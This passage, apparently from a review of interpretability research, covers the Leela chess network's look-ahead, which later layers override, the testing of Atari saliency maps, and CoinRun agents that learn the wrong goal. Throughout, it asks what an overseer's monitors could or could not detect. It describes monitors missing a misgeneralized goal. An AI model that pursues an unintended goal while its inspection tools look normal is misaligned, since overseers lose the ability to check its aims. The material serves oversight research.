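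The interventions give stronger evidence than a probe alone could, but most of it comes from one kind of position. In 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the remaining puzzles, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares it with others.

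### Further ahead, and along more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addresses both limits. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most in "112" puzzles, where the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere. When all three moves landed on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. In "123" puzzles, where every move lands on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. A monitor built around L12H12 would therefore detect one tactical pattern well but miss many of the others.

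The network's look-ahead extended beyond the third move, but unevenly. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in "11223" puzzles and almost none in "11233" puzzles. Probes on the trained network predicted the seventh move's square with low accuracy, though better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz puts the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

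He also collected 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When he corrupted the squares that one line needed, the network often switched to the other. This suggests that the network considers several lines, which brings it closer to meeting the stricter definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use.

### Reading a move out of every layer

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that the network failed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied those failures with the *logit lens*. They run the network up to some layer, set everything the later layers would add to zero, and pass the result to the ordinary policy head. They keep the later layers' rescaling steps because the policy head expects rescaled activations. This produces a full set of move probabilities for each layer. The method involves no new training, so it cannot learn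 the answer by itself, as a powerful probe might.

These intermediate policies play recognizable chess. When the team entered them in a tournament, the policy read from the bare input had a rating of 351, the layer 11 policy 1117, the layer 13 policy 1670 and the complete network 2268.

Using almost the same filters as the earlier study, the team found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 of what the team calls *forgotten puzzles*, which the network solved in an earlier layer but not in its output. In each forgotten puzzle, the network would have played the rest of the winning line correctly if given the first move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Almost half were forced checkmates.

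Forgotten puzzles also appear in a less selective sample of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, of which the network solved 88.6%. The team's reported percentages imply that about 450 of the puzzles were forgotten, or roughly two in five of the network's failures.

### A rook sacrifice that the network found and dropped

In one forgotten puzzle, White can give check by capturing on g7 with a rook. After Black takes the rook, White can take Black's queen on h4. The network moves White's king to f1 instead. The table tracks three moves through the layers.

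| Layer | Rook takes g7 (correct) | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Output | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

By layer 10 the network ranks the sacrifice first, and the probability it gives the greedy capture on a7 is falling. The king move then rises from almost zero to first place within a few layers. Stockfish, the conventional engine, puts White about six pawns ahead after the sacrifice and two and a half pawns behind after the king move, so the late change gives up a winning position.

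This trace does not prove that the network found the sacrifice through look-ahead. Capturing on g7 was already the top-ranked move at layer 0, and early layers tend to rank captures highly in general, so the sacrifice could have ranked well there simply because it starts with a capture.

### The look-ahead still worked

To check for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. By the team's criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

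The researchers then tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13. Cutting the single link in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can take other routes, so 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead. Simpler preferences may still have been enough to put the correct move first in many forgotten puzzles.

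The override happens late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention step. The only step left before the policy head processes each square separately and cannot bring in new information from the rest of the board, so the override is unlikely to reflect a newly discovered flaw in the plan.

An overseer who read the network's layer 12 activations on the rook puzzle might have predicted a sacrifice on g7. The readout would have been accurate, and interventions might have confirmed that the information affected the output, but the prediction would have been wrong. A causal test can show that a plan influences the action, but a competing influence can outweigh it. In another forgotten puzzle, a mate in two, cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was affecting the output,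 although the network would not have played the move even with the link intact.

### A preference for safe play

The quiet replacements suggested a preference for safety, so the team measured what each layer's policy favours. For a concept $c$, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, they averaged the change each legal move would bring, weighted by the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ that layer $\ell$ gives the move:

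$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(\text{after } m) - c(\text{before})\bigr]$$

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

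The team tested whether this shift causes the override by *steering*, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. They computed the direction that would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. At the steering strength that worked best on the general set, the network solved 519 more of those puzzles but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate collection that the team had not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped far less.

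Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than undo an override. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, checks or captures, so almost any push towards aggressive play might raise the score. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each of 31 concepts separates such moves from others. Concepts that separated them better tended to steer better, but the concept of the opponent's threats exceeded this trend by more than any other concept did. This supports the view that a preference for safety is a cause, though they cannot say how the network implements that preference.

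An overseer could not fix the problem by trusting layer 13 instead, because the final layer also makes the network much stronger. The final layer's rating is about 600 points higher than layer 13's, and layer 13's policy picks the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the complete network solves.

The training target does not seem to be at fault either. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the results of a search, so the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. The team concludes that the network learned a habit that works well in ordinary games and carried it over to positions where the habit fails.

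### When the value head disagrees

The network's own value head might help detect these mistakes. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In the rook puzzle, it estimated White's chance of winning at 99.5% after the sacrifice and 0.9% after the king move.

The two heads don't contradict each other when the network chooses its move, though. For the puzzle position, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, with a draw the most likely result. The average rises to 75.6% when the network is run again after the correct move. An overseer who logged one value estimate per turn would see nothing strange.

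To expose the disagreement, an overseer has to try each legal move and evaluate the resulting position, which typically takes 30 to 40 extra passes through the network. This is practical in chess because the rules give the exact result of every move. The overseer would also need to know how often the check raises a false alarm, which the 97.0% figure doesn't measure because it comes only from positions where the network had already gone wrong.

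### Switching the search back on

Trying moves and evaluating the results is what Leela's search does anyway. At each step, it explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability from the policy head, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. A low $P(a)$ delays the first visit to a good move, but after that visit, a high value estimate raises $Q(a)$ and the search keeps returning to the move. In the rook puzzle, a single evaluation of the position after the sacrifice would give a 99.5% chance of winning.

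Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different search budgets, counting a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move. They also ran a version whose policy came from layer 13.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
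| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a reasonable budget, the override mostly just delays the engine. Search corrects a mistaken policy only where the value estimates are accurate, so it can fail too, but the normal engine failed at every budget on only 71 of the 8,648 puzzles. The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, usually because the value head wrongly rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search did little further exploration there.

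An overseer of the full engine would therefore do better to read the visit counts, which determine the move, than the plan in any layer of the network. If an agent acts on a single pass, no search can correct an override in its last layer, so the override directly affects its behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they traced the cause in only one and leave open whether similar overrides affect systems outside chess in the same way.

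## Atari agents: what saliency maps show and what they do not

The experiments on Leela relied on knowing where the network stores information about each square. Agents that play Atari 2600 games receive only a grid of pixels, with no labels showing which pixels belong to the ball or an enemy. The most common method for explaining these agents is the saliency map. It shows only which pixels the agent's output is sensitive to, but researchers have often read it as showing what the agent attends to and why it acts as it does.

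### Three ways to compute a map

*Gradient* methods, also called Jacobian methods, calculate how fast the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. They are quick, but such tiny changes may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game, and the maps can be hard to interpret.

*Perturbation* methods alter one region of the screen, run the network again and compare the outputs. The simplest version covers the region with a grey square, but the square adds edges and a colour that were not there before. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the region instead, which makes the agent less certain about what is there. Their saliency score for the policy at pixel $(i,j)$ and time $t$ is

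$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around $(i,j)$. The function $\pi_u$ gives the network's *logits*, one raw score per action, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Replacing the logits with the value estimate in the same calculation produces a second map. The team computes a score at every fifth pixel in each direction and fills in the rest.

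Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2, 1, 0). Blurring the ball changes them to (0, 1, 0), so the ball's score is ½ × 2² = 2. Blurring another object raises all three logits by 2, to (4, 3, 2), so that object's score is ½ × (2² + 2² + 2²) = 6. The second object looks three times as important, but blurring it doesn't change the action probabilities. This is because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

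*Object* methods compute saliency for whole objects. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) finds objects by matching the screen against stored templates, paints over each one with the background colour, and measures how much the Q-value of the chosen action falls. The resulting map shows objects people can name, but someone has to supply the templates.

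### What the maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that have a memory of earlier frames and output both a policy and a value estimate. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. The team concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's predictability, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. Before seeing the map, they had watched the agent play and thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high.

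That would be a valuable warning, since such an agent might fail against other opponents. But the blur affects only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could be tracking the ball from earlier frames. Blurring the ball once would then change little. Changing the opponent or the ball's path could have tested this.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. The value map suddenly brightened at the left end of the wall and stayed bright for the next 70 frames, which Greydanus and colleagues interpreted as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". In Space Invaders, they saw both maps concentrate on one alien before the agent shot it, and inferred that the agent was aiming at individual targets rather than firing indiscriminately.

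### Agents that relied on the wrong cue

Greydanus and colleagues also built agents with a known fault. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded a strong agent's most likely move, and trained new agents to imitate that agent. Control agents got random hint pixels. All the agents played at or above human level, and the team could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them. But their saliency maps differed in all three games, with the hint pixels lit up only for the agents with useful hints.

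This is the best evidence in the study that the method can expose a bad reason for good behaviour. However, the team already knew what the reason was, and the cue sat in its own strip of the screen. A cue that overlaps with something the agent should use would be much harder to spot.

The maps also helped with agents that had failed to learn a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the emptied corridors but not the ghosts they were supposed to avoid. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In Frostbite, the map highlighted the final goal instead of the platform the agent needed to jump to next. In the racing game Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. The maps were most useful in Ms. Pac-Man, because the researchers could confirm the missing penalty without relying on the map.

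### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) investigated how often researchers check such interpretations. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the claims were from Greydanus and colleagues, none with such evidence, although the list leaves out their hint-pixel test.

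One of the three tested claims, based on saliency maps, was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions. To check it, the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

Other claims were impossible to test as written. One said that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no one has said what observation would show that the agent had *not* misunderstood. They propose that claims take a standard form:

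> {concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Breakout tunnel, this becomes "bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in it moving the paddle to hit the ball towards that region". The claim is now testable, because if the agent recognizes tunnels, a tunnel somewhere else should also be salient.

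### Why they changed the game instead of the pixels

A saliency map comes from intervening on pixels and measuring the effect. But the game draws those pixels from a hidden *game state*, which records where every object is. Blurring a patch of the screen does not change the game state, and it produces an image the game would never draw. The network was not trained on such images, so its response to them may reveal little about how it plays. Changing pixels also may not change anything a person would name, such as "tunnel" or "enemy".

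Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly and then draws the screen as usual. They looked for changes that preserve the concept under test. For example, mirroring the Breakout wall moves the tunnel but leaves it intact. They contrast such changes with "fat-hand" interventions, which also alter something else that matters. Teleporting the agent's character to a new position might do this.

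### The tunnel that stopped being salient

The researchers trained agents on two games with A2C, a common RL algorithm, and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same altered states. The tunnel was bright on the map of the original Breakout frame. When they mirrored the bricks, or the bricks, ball and paddle together, the bright pattern did not move with the tunnel. They also slid the wall sideways by various distances, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel, as it should have under the hypothesis.

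Saliency near the tunnel therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was. This undermines the claim that an agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general because its saliency map highlights one. However, the test measured saliency and not where the agent hit the ball, so the agent could still aim at tunnels on both sides of the screen, using different visual cues for each.

### A score display that matters, for unknown reasons

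Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover every passage on the board while avoiding enemies. The maps were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player's own character, which suggested that the agent might be using the score as a guide to where it was on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the display in four ways and compared each altered game with the original over the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. For each manipulation, they calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency. These are the results for object maps:

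| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 6.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The main text says that all but one of these correlations are insignificant, but according to the p-values in the appendix, all but one are significant. The correlations are weak either way, and the largest accounts for about 7.5% of the variation (0.274²).

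The agent earned less reward under the manipulations, usually because it died early, and how much less depended on the manipulation. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results.

The experiment also partly supports the saliency maps. Changing the displayed score does not move an enemy or block a passage, so an agent that ignored the score would have played as before. The maps correctly indicated that the score affects this agent, but they could not show how the agent uses it or which change to it would harm the agent's play most.

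### Enemies at a distance

In Amidar, enemies close to the player also looked more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. The team measured the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again.

They report no correlation in either case for object maps, although their figures include some weak ones in ordinary play. The perturbation maps are better evidence for their point. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 and very small p-values. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one had a p-value below 0.05. Something else that varies during play, such as the enemy's position on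 the board, probably produced most of the original pattern. Anyone who only watched the maps would have seen a real correlation and wrongly concluded that being closer made the enemies more salient.

### How far the criticism reaches

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore and suggest hypotheses, not to explain behavior. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, which had no memory. They say they chose the agent arbitrarily because their aim was to demonstrate a way of testing explanations. They chose the three hypotheses after watching for "atypical, interesting or popular behaviors". Three failures are enough to show that convincing interpretations can be wrong, but not to estimate how often.

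The recommendation holds without such an estimate. An overseer cannot tell whether an untested interpretation is correct, and testing it is often easy if the environment can be changed. If it can't, the researchers suggest editing the pixels by hand to imitate a changed game state, which is more tedious. They also warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory, like those of Greydanus and colleagues.

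### Replies from people who build the maps

One reply is that the early maps used the wrong formula. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that both blurring and object methods highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess examples, removing White's queen makes every move worse, so the older methods mark the queen as important even though it plays no part in the tactic. Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures $\Delta p$, the fall in the chosen action's probability when a feature is altered. It then compares the probabilities of the other actions, relative to one another, before and after. If $D$ is the size of that change,

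$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

In the earlier example, where every action's score rose by 2, $\Delta p$ is zero, so SARFA gives the object a saliency of zero. If altering another object lowers the chosen action's probability by 0.6 but leaves the other actions' relative probabilities unchanged, then $K = 1$ and $S = 0.75$. If the same 0.6 drop instead comes with enough change in those relative probabilities to lower $K$ to 0.2, $S$ falls to 0.3.

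Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, instead build an attention module into the agent, so the saliency map comes from a part of the network that processes the image. The agent plays about as well as one without the module. The paper compares the agent's maps with data from human players, but a close match does not show that a map is faithful, because an agent can play well using parts of the image that people ignore.

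A third response to the difficulty of interpreting single saliency maps is to look for trends across many. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency changes during training. It cites earlier work in which the saliency maps of Atari agents grew more similar to human gaze patterns as the agents improved. Tracking saliency this way could help a developer notice when an agent is developing unusually, but finding out why would still require an experiment.

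None of these replies answers the main objection, which is that even a more precise map of what affects an action does not show what the agent takes an object to be or what it is trying to do with it.

### Benchmarks for the maps themselves

A more basic problem is that the maps may not correctly identify what the output is sensitive to. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five saliency map methods on agents trained to play four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. The agents used DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values.

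For their *sanity check*, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. A faithful map should change a lot, because the network no longer computes what it learned. Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' maps depended relatively little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Counting only the chosen action instead of all actions largely fixed this, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the formula.

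The second test starts with a screen on which every pixel has been overwritten. It restores the original pixels in small batches, from the most to the least salient, and records how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returns. A good map should bring it back early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues overwrote the pixels with either black or random values. These are average scores for the Pac-Man agent, measured by how much better the network rates its chosen action than the state as a whole:

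| Map | Black pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Covering with black squares | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA scored highest of all the methods on the black-pixel test and lowest on the random-pixel test, where it did worse than a random map. With a noisy perturbation instead, it scored 1.12 on the random-pixel test but dropped to about the level of a random map on the black-pixel test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps initially beat every method on the random-pixel test, though by margins far smaller than the variation between states.

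SARFA was best at finding what affects the choice of action, while covering the screen with squares was better at finding what affects the overall value of the state. None of the SARFA maps the team examined marked the game score as relevant, while all the other methods regularly did. Before computing a map, an overseer would have to decide whether to ask about the action or the state's value and what kind of missing information to simulate, and either choice could change the result.

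Later work has not settled which method to trust. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces VisionMask, which learns to generate maps for specific actions and beats five other methods on faithfulness across six RL environments. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the results of faithfulness tests still depend on how large the altered regions are, what replaces them and which output the test measures.

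Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that saliency maps are hard to check because there is no known right answer to compare them with. They point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. They propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console, whose workings engineers know completely. They rebuilt it as a program that supports gradient methods and matches a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. A researcher can use an explanation method to identify which byte of memory produced a pixel, then compare the result with the true answer. A method that fails there would be hard to trust elsewhere, but one that passes could still fail on a trained network, which is a very different kind of system.

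### Whether people understand agents better with a map

Even a faithful map helps an overseer only if the overseer draws the right conclusions from it. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The number who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the same videos with saliency maps. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the gain might have come from a second look. Iyer and colleagues found that their object maps were no more helpful than ordinary screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do next.

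People can do worse with a poor saliency map than with none. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players puzzles that an engine had solved, with or without saliency maps for the engine's moves. Players solved 56.67% without a map, 72.41% with SARFA, 40.84% with Greydanus and colleagues' method and 24.60% with Iyer and colleagues' method. The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' method as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures. The experiment measures whether a map helps players find the right move. If an engine had found a move for a strange reason, a map that faithfully showed that reason would probably have been a poor hint.

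*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a more controlled experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects, and participants predicted its choice before seeing it. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got bars showing the agent's estimate of future reward from each source, such as damage to enemy forts, and one got both maps and bars. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

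Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly better than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw the bars scored better than people who did not (p = 0.012). The effect of the saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent's value estimates included penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking enemies. This was a real flaw, left over from random moves during training. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. Two of the four groups had maps, so about half of the fifteen would be expected to have seen them even if the maps made no difference. The evidence for the maps is therefore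 weaker here too.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations got the right answer from simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice between similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Predictions did not improve with practice in any group. The game was simple and the participants were beginners, so experts who study one agent for weeks might do better.

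Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to work out an agent's goal instead of predicting its next move. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour in one situation.

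| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

This is a hard test for SARFA, which explains a single action, and each person answered only four questions per method. But the errors were not random, because for all four agents, the goal people chose most often from the saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those that mattered in the network's decisions. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only about 24% of those 188 answers were right.

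Towers and colleagues report the same combination of poor accuracy and high confidence in two earlier studies that used other kinds of explanation. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people altered game frames that would have made the agent act differently, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined video summaries with reward bars. In their own study, the agent trained to lose lives should have alarmed an overseer most, but people who saw its saliency maps most often said it was trying to eat dots.

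## CoinRun and maze agents: whether inspection finds a wrongly learned goal

People in the Ms. Pac-Man study knew that the agent's goal was in question and chose from a short list of answers. An overseer usually has neither advantage. CoinRun, a simple platform game, is a more realistic test because researchers inspected an agent closely before anyone had shown that its goal was wrong. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined how a CoinRun agent recognizes objects and estimates its chances of success. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin and found that agents trained on this game mostly ran past it.

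### A coin that was always at the end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. A program generates each level with its own layout of platforms, enemies and other hazards. The agent starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and collecting it earns the only reward. An agent that aims for the coin therefore earns the same reward in every level as one that aims for the right-hand end.

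Langosco and colleagues found a clear case of goal misgeneralization in agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agents could reach, the agents still dodged obstacles and enemies competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The team plots how often this happened but gives no percentages in the text. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The agent died or got stuck in some of the other 41% of levels, so that figure doesn't measure how often it ran past the coin.

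Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. They compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$, one in which it pursues some reward function $R$ and one in which it follows a fixed rule $d$ without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each reward function or rule. The agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The team tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that mostly wandered at random got 0.0674. The sums become too large to compute in complex environments, so in CoinRun the researchers judged the agent's goal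 by watching it play.

### How much variety in training fixed it

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more random levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure. They also found that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere when they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level in training.

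A little variety in training did not always prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they widened the area where cheese could appear during training, the mouse still used location as a guide until the area was quite large. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half were useless.

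Training usually maximizes average reward, which helps explain why rare exceptions may not correct a wrong goal. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes the agent's largest expected *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The rare level then matters a great deal, because the agent's regret there is large. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately achieves the minimax objective. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomization, though they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

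### The policy and the value estimate learned different goals

Each CoinRun agent has one network with separate outputs for the policy and the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues checked what the value estimate responded to by comparing it across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

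The team then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet gone through, so an agent seeking high value would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The policy had learned something like "move right", while the value estimate had learned something like "get to the wall".

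This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to read an agent's goal from its value estimate. The estimate would have correctly shown that the coin mattered little, but it would have given the wrong destination. The mismatch is possible because this kind of agent uses its value estimate to guide training, not to choose moves.

The researchers also made gradient saliency maps of the value estimate. In these maps, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin, but the researchers could not tell whether the coin mattered too. Some hazards appeared to raise the estimate. The comparison with and without the coin was much clearer because it changed one thing that people can name.

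### What Hilton and colleagues could see

Hilton and colleagues trained their network on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. Because the coin gives the only reward, the network's value estimate is effectively the probability of finishing the level, slightly reduced for delay.

The researchers used an attribution method that divides the value estimate among the activations in a hidden layer. They then compressed the results into a few recurring patterns, which they call *features*, and labelled each one from the image patches that activated it most strongly. Some features detected coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. An interactive display showed which objects raised or lowered the value estimate at each moment.

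The agent failed about one level in 200, and the display usually helped the team understand why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent could not remember the buzzsaw and drifted towards it in mid-air. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and accidentally stepped off a box onto an enemy.

The researchers also found moments when the network detected objects that were not there. The value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so someone watching it play would have missed them.

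### Making the agent blind to one hazard

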